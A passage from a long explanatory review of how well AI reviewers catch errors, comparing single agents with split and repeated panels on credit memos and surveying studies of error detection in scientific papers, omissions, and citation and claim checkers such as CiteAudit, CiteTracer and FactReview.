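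Which requirements share a call probably matters too. Liu tried only one way of pairing them, which put R1 and R3 in different calls. Those two requirements account for about four-fifths of the added false alarms on Sonnet and the larger Qwen model. Putting R1 and R3 in the same call might have prevented most of those false alarms.

### The instruction to decide each requirement once

In all the runs that produced these results, the agents had an unusual instruction to consider each requirement only once, explain in at most three sentences what they had compared, and give a verdict. Liu also switched off the models' separate reasoning mode.

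The reason was that in a preliminary run, the larger Qwen model kept revising its reasoning until it ran out of space, and about 6 percent of its calls returned no verdict. Liu counts a missing verdict as a mistake. The single agent loses six verdicts when a call fails, while the split panel loses only two, so these failures would have distorted the comparison.

Liu then ran 100 of the memos with and without the instruction. The table shows how many percentage points splitting added to recall and to the false-alarm rate in each case.

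| Model | Recall, with | Recall, without | False alarms, with | False alarms, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | +13.3 | +8.4 | +11.0 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +7.1 | +0.4 | +3.5 | +12.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | +2.2 | +7.1 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | −0.4 | −1.3 | +0.8 | +2.1 |

Without the instruction, splitting the review among three reviewers no longer improves recall on the larger Qwen model, and the increase in false alarms more than triples. Calls that ran out of space explain part of this, but even among completed verdicts, splitting raises recall by less than 1 point and the false-alarm rate by 8 points. On Haiku, splitting helps more without the instruction.

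One possible explanation is that the instruction makes the single agent miss defects and splitting makes up for it. A masked defect comes with a plausible excuse, and a reviewer may need a second look to see through it. When Liu removed the instruction, the single agent caught more masked defects on all three models that had been missing some, and Haiku's catch rate rose by 7.5 points with almost no extra false alarms. But a comparison of the single agent without the instruction and the split panel with it was too noisy to confirm or rule out this explanation.

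Changing the prompt can also cost far less than adding agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on code changes that had introduced real bugs, which people later found and fixed. Using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7 percent at 5.55 times the cost. Prompting a single agent to explore the code more improved detection by up to 5.8 percent at 1.10 times the cost. The researchers counted only whether the known bug appeared among a reviewer's top comments, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

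### When an extra catch is worth the extra false alarms

Whether to split the list depends on how common defects are and on how much worse a missed defect is than a false alarm. Let *p* be the share of cells with a defect, *w*_M the cost of missing one and *w*_F the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per cell is

*E* = *p*(1 − *H*)*w*_M + (1 − *p*)*F* *w*_F

The first term is the cost of missed defects and the second is the cost of false alarms. If splitting raises recall by Δ*H* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*F*, it saves *p*Δ*H* *w*_M and adds (1 − *p*)Δ*F* *w*_F. The saving is larger than the added cost when

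*w*_M/*w*_F > (Δ*F*/Δ*H*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

For Haiku, Δ*F* is 0.0114 and Δ*H* is 0.052, so the first factor is 0.22. On Liu's memos, where 37 percent of cells have a defect, the second factor is 1.7, and the split panel is worth using even if a miss is only 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If 2 percent of cells had a defect, the second factor would be 49, and a miss would have to be about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. At that defect share, a miss would have to be 38 times as bad for the smaller Qwen model and 34 times as bad for the larger one.

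A set of 1,000 cells with a 2 percent defect rate has 20 defective cells and 980 correct ones. If Haiku's rates carried over, the arrangements would perform as follows.

| Arrangement | Defects caught (of 20) | Defects missed | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 16.5 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Split panel | 17.5 | 2.5 | 24 |
| Informed split panel | 17.2 | 2.8 | 13 |
| Repeated, majority | 16.9 | 3.1 | 3 |
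| Repeated, any flag | 18.6 | 1.4 | 28 |

The split panel catches one more defect than the single agent and raises 11 more false alarms, so the two break even when a miss counts 11 times as much as a false alarm. The any-flag rule catches two more defects than the single agent and raises about 16 more false alarms, or between 7 and 8 for each extra defect. It is therefore better than the split panel whenever the split panel is better than the single agent. The majority rule catches more defects than the single agent with fewer false alarms, and it has the lowest weighted error total of the five options until a miss counts about 15 times as much as a false alarm. Beyond that, the any-flag rule has the lowest total. Liu tried weights from 1 to 200, and the split panel did not come out best at any of them on any model. These totals leave out token use, which is higher for the repeated panel.

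But this ranking counts misfiled flags as false alarms. If they didn't count, Haiku's split panel would raise 9 or 10 false alarms per 1,000 cells instead of 24. It would then be the best arrangement when a miss is somewhere between 10 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm, provided the repeated panel has as few misfiled flags as the single agent. Sampling error also matters, because the margin of error on Haiku's Δ*F*/Δ*H* runs from 0.01 to 0.65, so the break-even at 2 percent could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 32.

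Precision also falls when defects are rare. For this reason, according to *HALLMARK* (2026), language models that check citations are worth using only where wrong citations are common or a person later filters out the false alarms.

### Filters that remove false alarms

A filter can also be another model call. In *Dude*, a study unrelated to the credit memos, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for places where a published research paper and its code disagree. The discrepancies were real ones from SciCoQA, an existing collection. In their system, also called Dude, one group of agents takes claims from the paper and looks for them in the code, while another starts from the code and looks in the paper. The second direction can reveal omissions, such as a step in the code that the paper never mentions.

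With GPT-5.4, the results were as follows.

| Arrangement | Recall | Precision | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 0.71 |
| Single agent told to search in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% | 0.75 |
| Team without a filter | 75.0% | 74.2% | 1.04 |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 0.76 |
| Dude with the filter removed | 81.5% | 74.3% | not reported |

Like the split panel in the credit-memo experiment, the unfiltered team found more discrepancies and raised more false alarms. The single agent told to search both ways showed smaller increases in both. Adding the filter raised precision by 19 points and lowered recall by 1 point, which is probably a single discrepancy, since all the recall figures fit a total of 92. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the filter raised precision by 12 points and again lowered recall by 1.

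The filter works in two steps. First, the agent that reads the code gets guidance on which kinds of detail are usually important enough to report. Then an agent that reads the paper discards details that have little to do with that paper's contribution. Storing a model's numbers at lower precision, for example, is important in a paper about compressing models but trivial in one about a new architecture. The filter can therefore use knowledge that the code agent lacked, which may be why it removes so many false alarms with so little downside. Dude also has a negotiation step, in which a paper agent corrects a code agent that has read too much into a vague sentence. Removing that step lowered both recall and precision.

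The precision figures leave out valid discrepancies that weren't in the collection, but a second test on 20 recent conference papers counted every report. In that test, the single agent made 29 valid reports and 3 invalid ones, the unfiltered team made 46 and 21, and Dude made 45 and 3.

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a team can even raise fewer false alarms than a single agent. In its team, four specialists check whether a mathematical model and its code match a problem described in words, and later stages combine and rank the findings. According to Liu's summary, the team raised no flags on 85 percent of 484 correct examples, compared with 48 percent for a single agent. Without the ranking stage, the team's figure was 64 percent. The team also did better on 6,292 models and programs written by language models, which makes this one of the few tests on AI-written work.

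### Longer documents and finer divisions

Liu gave each agent two requirements, but Anthropic advises giving each agent one. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared asking small open models to look for every type of error at once with asking for one type per query. The models reviewed Chinese financial documents in which GPT-4o had planted 15 types of errors, and experts had checked the errors. When the prompt included the whole document and a few examples, asking for one type per query raised average recall from 28.5 to 36.7 percent but cut precision from 36.9 to 15.8 percent.

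Some of that drop may come from real errors flagged under the wrong type. He and colleagues count a flag as correct only if it names the right type of error, so if a query about dates turns up a wrong unit of measurement, that counts as a false alarm. In their results for documents cut into chunks, the pattern is reversed, and asking about one type per query has the higher precision. This conflicts with their statement that asking for all types at once consistently did better, so two columns of their table may have been switched.

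Dividing a checklist among separate calls seems to make little difference to accuracy on short texts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models mark chemistry answers and chatbot replies against checklists. The models were about as accurate with the whole checklist in one call as with one item per call, although 3 to 14 percent of individual verdicts differed between the two methods.

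The length of the document may change this. Peng and colleagues had models check AI-written research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, which averaged 49,400. On the reports, putting four checks in one call instead of one changed balanced accuracy by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On the coding records, balanced accuracy fell for every model, and for most of them by 15 to 31 points. The size of these drops is uncertain, because this part of the study used a fifth of the data, with probably only about 30 failed checks among the coding records. But a drop is plausible, because a reviewer of a long record has to find scattered evidence for each check, and several searches through the same record may interfere with each other.

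A credit memo is much shorter than a plan or a paper, and the defects in Liu's memos were all contradictions that a program can verify from the text. Liu did not test omissions, claims that need an outside source, or questions of judgement. The agents in a split panel also used the same model and had no tools, so the results don't apply to a panel in which one reviewer opens the cited papers and another runs the code.

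## Planted and real errors in scientific papers: what AI reviewers find and miss

Research papers are longer than credit memos and contain more varied errors, including omissions. People wrote almost all the papers in the tests below. In most of the tests, researchers planted the errors, usually with a language model's help.

### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak listed 62 types of error in experimental psychology, from wrong statistics to unsupported causal claims, and planted ten errors in each of ten open-access papers. He gave the papers to nine configurations of general-purpose models and to two commercial review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

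| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
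| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

All three companies have since released stronger models, and with only 100 errors, a difference of a few catches means little. Systems that caught more errors generally also wrote more comments. The best one wrote 51 comments and caught about seven planted errors per paper, but nobody checked whether its other comments pointed to real faults. With reasoning switched off, however, the same model wrote 70 comments per paper and caught slightly fewer errors.

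Together, the nine general-purpose configurations caught 91 errors, and the two services raised the total to 93. Refine.ink's own total was middling, and it cost almost $9 per error caught, compared with about 4 cents for the best model. But it caught more of the errors that model missed than any other system did, so a reviewer with a middling total can still be useful on a panel. Refine.ink was among the strongest systems on study design, statistics and internal consistency, and among the weakest on causal inference, incomplete reporting and generalisability.

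Finding the 93 planted errors means reading eleven lists with 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper, before anyone removes duplicates. A merging step would have to cut these to a readable number without losing the planted errors, and Litvak did not test one. The systems also tended to miss some of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, eleven reviewers with these catch rates would together have missed almost none. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions.

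### Four kinds of error in eight fields

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* covers eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in 74 papers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected edits that looked like typos or didn't conflict with anything else in the paper. The two most expensive models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed only 24 of the papers, and the main results come from those 24.

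The researchers compared a single prompt with three more elaborate systems. OpenAIReview, an open-source tool, reads one passage at a time, along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims so far. In 'coarse (the apostrophe is part of the name), one agent forms an overview while others review the sections in parallel, and an editorial step then removes duplicates and filters the comments. How Reviewer3 works is not public. The table shows each system's recall, in percent, with its best model.

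| Kind of error | Single prompt, GPT-5.5 | OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 | 'coarse, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0 | 85.2 | 26.3 | 35.4 |
| False claim | 67.0 | 83.3 | 19.6 | 28.1 |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Small edit to a formula or number | 45.8 | 47.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| All | 59.8 | 71.6 | 20.7 | 26.5 |

The figures for faulty reasoning are the least certain, because the researchers planted only a few such errors, all in proofs. OpenAIReview improved most on the single prompt in catching false claims and experimental errors, where the contradicting evidence may be pages away and a running summary can help. It was barely better at catching small edits to formulas. Results also varied by field, with OpenAIReview catching 92 percent of the errors in econometrics but 46 percent in computational complexity. In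 mathematics, it caught 62 percent, while the single prompt caught 79 percent.

Part of OpenAIReview's advantage probably comes from making more comments. In a separate test with GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview produced about 22 comments on each weaker conference paper, while the single prompt produced about 7.

The result for 'coarse is the most relevant to parallel review. With each of the four cheaper models the researchers tested, 'coarse caught fewer errors than a single prompt to the same model. It caught 20.7 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 31.0 percent for the single prompt, and 12.8 percent with Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 31.4 percent. The researchers attribute this to its focus on the most important comments, but 'coarse with DeepSeek averaged 18 comments per paper on another set of papers, so that may be only part of the reason.

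Two other features could have contributed. An agent reviewing one section may not see a sentence in another section that contradicts it. A catch also counted only if a comment quoted the altered passage, so 'coarse could lose credit when its editorial step merged two comments and dropped that quotation. Running 'coarse without the editorial step would show how much the agents found before filtering.

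Pooling the errors each of the six models caught in OpenAIReview worked better than dividing the paper, raising recall from 71.6 to 83.3 percent. The researchers did not measure false alarms on these papers, but they put OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6 and let users vote on its comments, which received 407 likes and 283 dislikes. A language model then sorted the disliked comments by likely reason.

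| Likely reason for the dislike | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 109 | 39% |
| Correct point that the author dismissed | 63 | 22% |
| Minor nitpick | 49 | 17% |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 | 15% |
| Misread text, or unclear | 19 | 7% |

False alarms are the largest group, and nitpicks and excessive requests together make up another third. In their own check, the researchers disagreed with the model mainly over which comments were nitpicks and which were correct points, so the line between the two is blurred. These figures can't be turned into a false-alarm rate, because users voted on only 2.5 percent of the 27,587 comments and one paper drew 41 of the dislikes.

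### Why recall ranges from 12 to 72 percent

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found much lower recall. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 conference submissions containing 145 planted errors and caught 12.1 percent of them. When the prompt also told the models to cross-check numbers, tables and figures, they caught 22.2 percent. The higher and lower results can both be right, because recall depends heavily on several choices in a test's design. Each comparison below comes from a single study, so most other conditions stayed the same.

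| What changed | Comparison | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Ordinary review request, then one with an instruction to verify (*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*) | 12% → 22% |
| Model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then GPT-5.5, with the same prompt (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*) | 15% → 60% |
| Kind of error | Reversed trends, then invalid p-values, with Pixtral-Large (*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*) | 0% → 67% |
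| Reports allowed | GPT-5's top report, then its top ten (*FLAWS*) | 9% → 39% |
| Judge | o3, then Gemini 2.5 Pro, marking the same reports (*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*) | 50% → 80% |

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* used an ordinary review request for a score and a list of strengths and weaknesses. A model can produce both without comparing the abstract with the results table. Average scores were between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for papers the conference had clearly rejected, so the models were probably not reading very critically.

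The kind of error matters because some errors take less searching to find than others. A reviewer can see that a claim of significance with a p-value of 0.08 is wrong by reading one sentence. To notice that a sentence reverses a trend, the reviewer has to compare it with a table or another passage. Neither model caught any reversed trends under the ordinary prompt. The models caught fewer errors when they were also given the paper's figures, and half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the model had not received.

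Scoring rules differed too. The same study counted an error as caught only if the review said where it was and what was wrong, with quoted evidence. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also required a matching quotation but accepted any explanation that a judge model rated at least 3 out of 5.

The earlier *FLAWS* benchmark, from November 2025, consists of 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with one planted error that undermines a central claim. Five models had to list up to ten suspicious passages per paper, and the best, GPT-5, found 39.1 percent of the errors. The rise from 39 to 72 percent does not measure progress, because the researchers deliberately removed easy errors from *FLAWS*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the errors, and the researchers discarded those that the same model rated as too easy or found when it searched the altered paper. Only 7 percent of GPT-5's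 9,154 errors passed this filter. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* did almost the opposite, keeping an error only if Claude could confirm the contradiction from evidence in the paper.

In the final test, GPT-5 found 31 percent of the errors it had written, even though it had missed all of them during filtering. The change from source text to PDF, a different prompt and a more lenient scoring rule could explain some of this improvement. Even so, a second attempt seems able to find errors that the first one missed, so Litvak's finding that reruns added nothing probably does not hold in general.

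### Information that is missing

In one psychology paper, Litvak removed the details of the study's preregistration (the public record of a plan made before the data came in) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a careful reader would ask whether the authors had tried several analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but none of the eleven systems flagged this possibility.

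Models have trouble finding deleted text even when they are given the original. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models received an original document and an edited one. On a measure that combines recall and precision, they scored between 86 and 99.5 percent on added text, but their scores were on average 57 percent lower on deleted text. One explanation is that a language model's attention mechanism relates pieces of text to one another, and a deletion leaves no text to relate to. Placing a marker at each gap recovered much of the loss, but a reviewer can't add markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

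*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a situation closer to real reviewing. Judge models scored clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations, without an intact version of the note for comparison. Clinicians wrote most of the original notes, and language models corrected them against the transcripts. One fact was then removed, added or altered in each test note. The eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the intact one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact had been removed. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50 percent.

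Human readers may not share this weakness. In another study the researchers cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and other errors.

The judges improved when they had a list of facts to look for. The table compares the best ordinary judge with two methods that use such a list.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
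|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline with a separate verdict on each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that asks for a list and then a check, majority of three runs | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline draws up its list of facts from the transcript alone, and an audit removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. If the note lacks any critical fact, the pipeline flags the note and names the missing fact. The single prompt catches more omissions and costs less, but it flags a note only by scoring it below 10, so a clinician still has to find what is missing.

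When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, they got about a third of the improvement. The rest came from asking for separate verdicts.

How the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. The pipeline checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact hardly changed the average. With the false-alarm rate held at 2.1 percent, averaging the verdicts caught 7.6 percent of omissions in one subset of the notes, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6 percent. A review panel that averages its reviewers' scores could lose a single serious finding in the same way.

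Both methods still missed most omissions. They did worst when the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases, and the pipeline caught none. These omissions may matter less because the information is still in the note, but a reader who looks only in the usual place could miss it.

Research papers pose a further problem for this approach because they have no equivalent of the consultation transcript, from which a model can list what the note should contain. The list would have to come from another source, such as a journal's reporting rules or the study's preregistered plan, and it would have to be selective. A crude version of the method checked about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation and flagged 98.7 percent of the intact notes, because no real note contains everything that was said.

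### Errors that nobody planted

Recall on planted errors may not carry over to the mistakes that authors make, partly because a planted edit can leave traces. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant 1,164 contradictions in AI conference papers, and people rated 50 of them. In 34 percent of those 50, the raters thought that the altered text did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences. A reviewer could notice such a passage without understanding the science.

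Teo and colleagues mapped how each statement in a paper supports its main claims, and found that review systems caught fewer contradictions the further these were from a main claim. A test that alters mostly minor details will therefore show lower recall than one that alters the main results. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* warns that using language models to write and screen the errors may also bias a test in favour of AI reviewers, because such errors could lean towards mistakes that models notice easily.

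Withdrawn papers avoid some of these problems. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* uses 245 papers that their authors withdrew from the preprint server arXiv, each with a comment naming the error. About half are in mathematics and most of the rest are in physics. Five models, all from 2025, could each report up to five problems per paper. The best, OpenAI's o3, identified the acknowledged error in 48 percent of the papers when it read PDFs and in 51 percent when it read the source text.

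This is higher than the 39 percent that GPT-5, a newer model, reached on *FLAWS* with up to ten reports per paper, so real errors are not always harder to find than planted ones. But the two sets of errors were selected very differently. *FLAWS* kept errors that a model had missed, while the withdrawn papers contain errors that somebody had already found and that were serious enough that the authors withdrew the papers. Errors that nobody has noticed could be much harder to find.

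A model might also remember that a paper was withdrawn. The researchers gave the models no web access, so the models could not look up the comments, but they could have seen the comments in training. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models about 161 widely publicised retracted articles. In more than 80 percent of cases, they answered that the article had not been retracted. He did not test o3, but memory probably explains little of its result on far more obscure papers.

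The withdrawn papers are less useful for measuring false alarms, because the authors' comments name only one problem each. Two judge models read every report, and both accepted about 30 percent of o3's as correct. Individually, one accepted 37 percent and the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 55 percent, so the true precision is quite uncertain. Gemini sometimes guessed when details were missing. In one case, a report described an unnumbered equation, the authors' comment concerned equation 13, and Gemini treated the two as very likely the same.

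Thelwall also shows how little a bare claim of error can mean. He asked the same three models whether published articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods, and told them to leave out anything uncertain. They reported such errors in between 58 and 100 percent of the articles, and the rate depended much more on the model than on the journal. A reviewer that reports errors in nearly every paper doesn't help an editor decide which papers to examine. When Thelwall checked some of the claims about 30 articles, he found wrong ones, trivial ones such as a missing decimal point, and two that were plausible but too complex to confirm.

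Mathematics allows a stricter test of a reported error, because a single counterexample shows that a general statement is false. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes how the research group MathArena searched 793 mathematics preprints. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and looked for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and graded how serious the problem was.

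| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Almost two thirds of the earlier papers had at least a small fault in the statement of a main theorem, but only about 6 percent had a major one. So an AI reviewer that reports errors in most papers may be right but not very useful unless it also rates how serious they are. A mathematician can also often check a counterexample faster than a general complaint about a proof.

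The search does not measure recall, because nobody knows how many of the theorems without a counterexample are also false. It also can't reveal a faulty proof of a true theorem. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, points out that the search covers only a paper's main results. The report's own test uses 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, and lists 717 defects in them, including unsupported proof steps and faulty definitions. Most of these defects came to light through corrections in later versions. Because they are listed in advance, the test can measure recall on real errors.

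Only two papers in the later group had major errors, so the drop after July 2026 rests on a small count, but the earlier rate would have produced about eight. Proofs and Prompts offers two explanations. Some authors may have run an AI check before posting and fixed what it found, as many of Gehrunger's colleagues told him they now do. Or the newer papers may contain more AI-written mathematics, in which a model has more trouble finding errors. More than a quarter of papers on the server acknowledged AI use in those two months.

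If the explanation is that authors had already corrected their papers, the checks are removing many serious errors. If instead errors are harder to find in AI-written arguments, AI reviewers will miss more as AI systems write more of the papers, and a falling error count would be misleading. Comparing papers that acknowledge AI use with papers from the same months that don't would be a first test of which explanation is right, although some authors may not disclose AI use. A better test would be to plant the same false steps in human-written and AI-written proofs of the same theorems and compare how many the reviewer finds in each.

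## FactReview and CiteAudit: checking claims and references against outside evidence

A reviewer cannot tell from a paper's text alone whether its factual claims are true, as with the misquoted trial in the paper on night-shift nurses. Checking the facts in such a paper means answering four questions, each of which requires different evidence.

| Question | In the paper on nurses | Evidence needed |
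|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | Is there an earlier trial with this title and these authors? | Bibliographic databases |
| Does it say what the paper claims? | Did that trial find a gain of 40 minutes? | The full report of the trial |
| Do the paper's claims match its results? | Does the gain in the abstract agree with the output of the analysis? | The results tables or, better, the saved output |
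| Does the code produce those results? | Does the script give the same gain when someone runs it? | The code, the data and a working computer setup |

Errors can remain even if the answer to all four questions is yes. Rerunning a faulty script gives the same wrong number, so someone also has to read the code.

### Does the cited work exist?

Language models probably produce large numbers of invented references, although some invented references may come from paper mills or deliberate manipulation. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of agents that check each reference in up to four stages. One agent reads the PDF and extracts the title, authors, venue and web address. The system then looks for the reference in a memory of those it has already verified. If it finds nothing there, a web agent searches Google and downloads the top five pages, and a judge model decides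 whether any of them matches. If none does, another agent fetches the record from a scholarly database such as Google Scholar, and the judge compares again. The system counts a reference as hallucinated if it fails this last comparison.

The judge also rejects a match if the only evidence is another paper's reference list. Without that rule, an invented reference that several papers had copied could pass as real. The memory may be weaker, because it accepts any reference similar enough to a verified one, so a copy with one added author might be accepted.

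Shi and colleagues tested the system on two sets of references. For the first, they altered 2,500 real references, giving 1,000 a wrong title, 1,000 wrong authors and 500 a wrong venue, year or identifier. The second contained 467 hallucinated references from real manuscripts. The table gives both sets of counts they report.

| Test set | Bad references missed | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
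| Altered on purpose | 0 or 72 of 2,500 | 167 or 136 of 3,586 |
| From real manuscripts | 0 or 23 of 467 | 100 or 149 of 2,889 |

On either set of counts, recall is at least 95 percent and the false-alarm rate is between 3.5 and 5.2 percent. The researchers excluded references they could not agree on, so both sets lack some of the hardest cases.

CiteAudit does not break down its system's errors by kind, but removing parts of the system gives some clues. Without the scholarly database, recall on the manuscript references fell to 68 percent, which means that many hallucinated references look real in a general web search. When exact string matching replaced the judge model, the system still caught every bad reference, but precision fell from 86.1 to 22.5 percent because abbreviations, small typos and formatting differences made real references look false.

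*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, which has a third verdict, besides real and fake, for references that need a human check. This verdict covers author-name variants such as "Kate" for "Katherine", non-academic sources such as blog posts, and page numbers or other details that no database records. CiteTracer gave the third verdict to all 271 such references in its main test, which included no blog posts or similar sources. GPT-5.5 labelled 174 of them hallucinated. CiteTracer had an advantage because it was designed around these categories, but its use of specialist judges also mattered. It sends each doubtful reference to one of three, depending on how the reference differs from the evidence. When a single general judge replaced them and used the same evidence, its combined score for precision and recall on that verdict fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of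 100.

Extracting references from a PDF also causes errors. CiteTracer wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of real references as hallucinated when it had the authors' bibliography file, and 6.8 percent when it had only the PDF.

Other tools raise false alarms much more often. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five reference checkers, not including CiteAudit or CiteTracer, on 104 references from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest good references, 20, but missed 15 problematic ones. HalRef had a balanced accuracy of 49 percent, about the same as guessing. The researchers blame faulty PDF extraction, incomplete records and limited database coverage. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document.

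Even with CiteAudit's lower false-alarm rate, most of its flags would fall on real references when invented ones are rare. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate that 0.39 percent of references in arXiv papers from 2025 were hallucinated, or 39 in 10,000. At its rates on real manuscripts, CiteAudit would catch nearly all 39 but also flag about 345 to 515 real references, so only one flag in 10 to 15 would point to an invented work. Some of the other flags would still be useful, because CiteAudit also looks for real works cited with the wrong authors or year.

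### Does the cited work say what the paper claims?

Misquoting a real study seems to be far more common than inventing one. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* (Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu) cites an estimate that 25 percent of citations in medical journals are inaccurate. Checking that a reference exists does not show whether it is quoted accurately.

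The same researchers tested models from 2024 on a collection that included 220 known misquotations. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of them, caught 25 percent when it received the whole cited article and 51 percent when a search tool first picked out the five most relevant sentences. Overall accuracy was 69 percent with both methods, so the search tool probably also led to more false alarms. The labels are uncertain too, because the people who labelled the citations agreed only weakly on which were accurate (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

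DeepSciVerify, a newer system (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026), first has a model compare the claim with the abstract of the cited paper. If the abstract neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the system looks for the full text, retrieves the two most relevant passages and has the model check the claim against them. The abstract settled 67 percent of cases. The system scored 86.7 out of 100, 4.5 points more than the best model using abstracts alone. However, the final test had only 91 claims, so the gain amounts to about four of them. GPT-3.5 had written the contradicted claims by negating correct ones, and real misquotations are often less obvious.

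The choice of model for the first stage matters because models make different mistakes. With only the abstract, GPT-5.4 labeled 33 percent of supported claims as unsettled, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 34 percent of unsettled claims as supported. In a two-stage system, GPT-5.4's mistake leads to an extra search, but Claude's ends the check with an unsettled claim marked as supported.

A citation can also be accurate and still give credit to the wrong people. In *From existence checking to semantic auditing* (Ansorge, 2026), a water researcher examines a published passage that cites a 2024 paper for the term "virtual water", which John Antony Allan introduced in the 1990s. The 2024 paper exists and may well define the term correctly, so a system that only compares the sentence with the source would probably pass it. Finding the fault requires a search for earlier work or a reviewer who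 knows the field.

### How FactReview judges a claim

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the four questions than the citation checkers do. It first has a model list a paper's verifiable claims. The model splits a statement if its parts need different evidence, and records the conditions under which each claim is supposed to hold. The researchers made complete lists for 60 papers, which had about 120 claims each.

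Separate agents then collect different kinds of evidence. To check a claim of novelty, the literature agent looks for the closest earlier work and must read the relevant passage before citing it. Other checks cover derivations and experimental design, for example whether a comparison isolates the component the authors credit for an improvement. If the code is available, an agent finds the part that implements the claim and writes an execution plan. The plan lists the claim to test, the command to run, the expected output and the conditions that must match the paper. Writing the plan first makes it harder to treat a successful run of an unrelated script as evidence.

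The agents report whether their evidence is sufficient, and an ordinary program then applies fixed rules to decide each claim's final status. A claim is Supported if enough evidence covers it, Flawed if there is a demonstrated error, and Questioned if there is a specific, documented concern but part of the matter remains open. All other claims are Unverified.

By default, the program can label a claim Supported only if at least two thirds of the checks that apply to it return sufficient supporting evidence. Two out of three are enough, but a claim with only one or two applicable checks must pass all of them. The program also withholds the label if a contradiction is unresolved or if the evidence covers only a narrower version of the claim.

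### False support

Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers, mostly from machine-learning venues. FactReview's own software listed candidate claims, and annotators corrected the list and labelled each claim. Two annotators working independently chose the same label 82.6 percent of the time.

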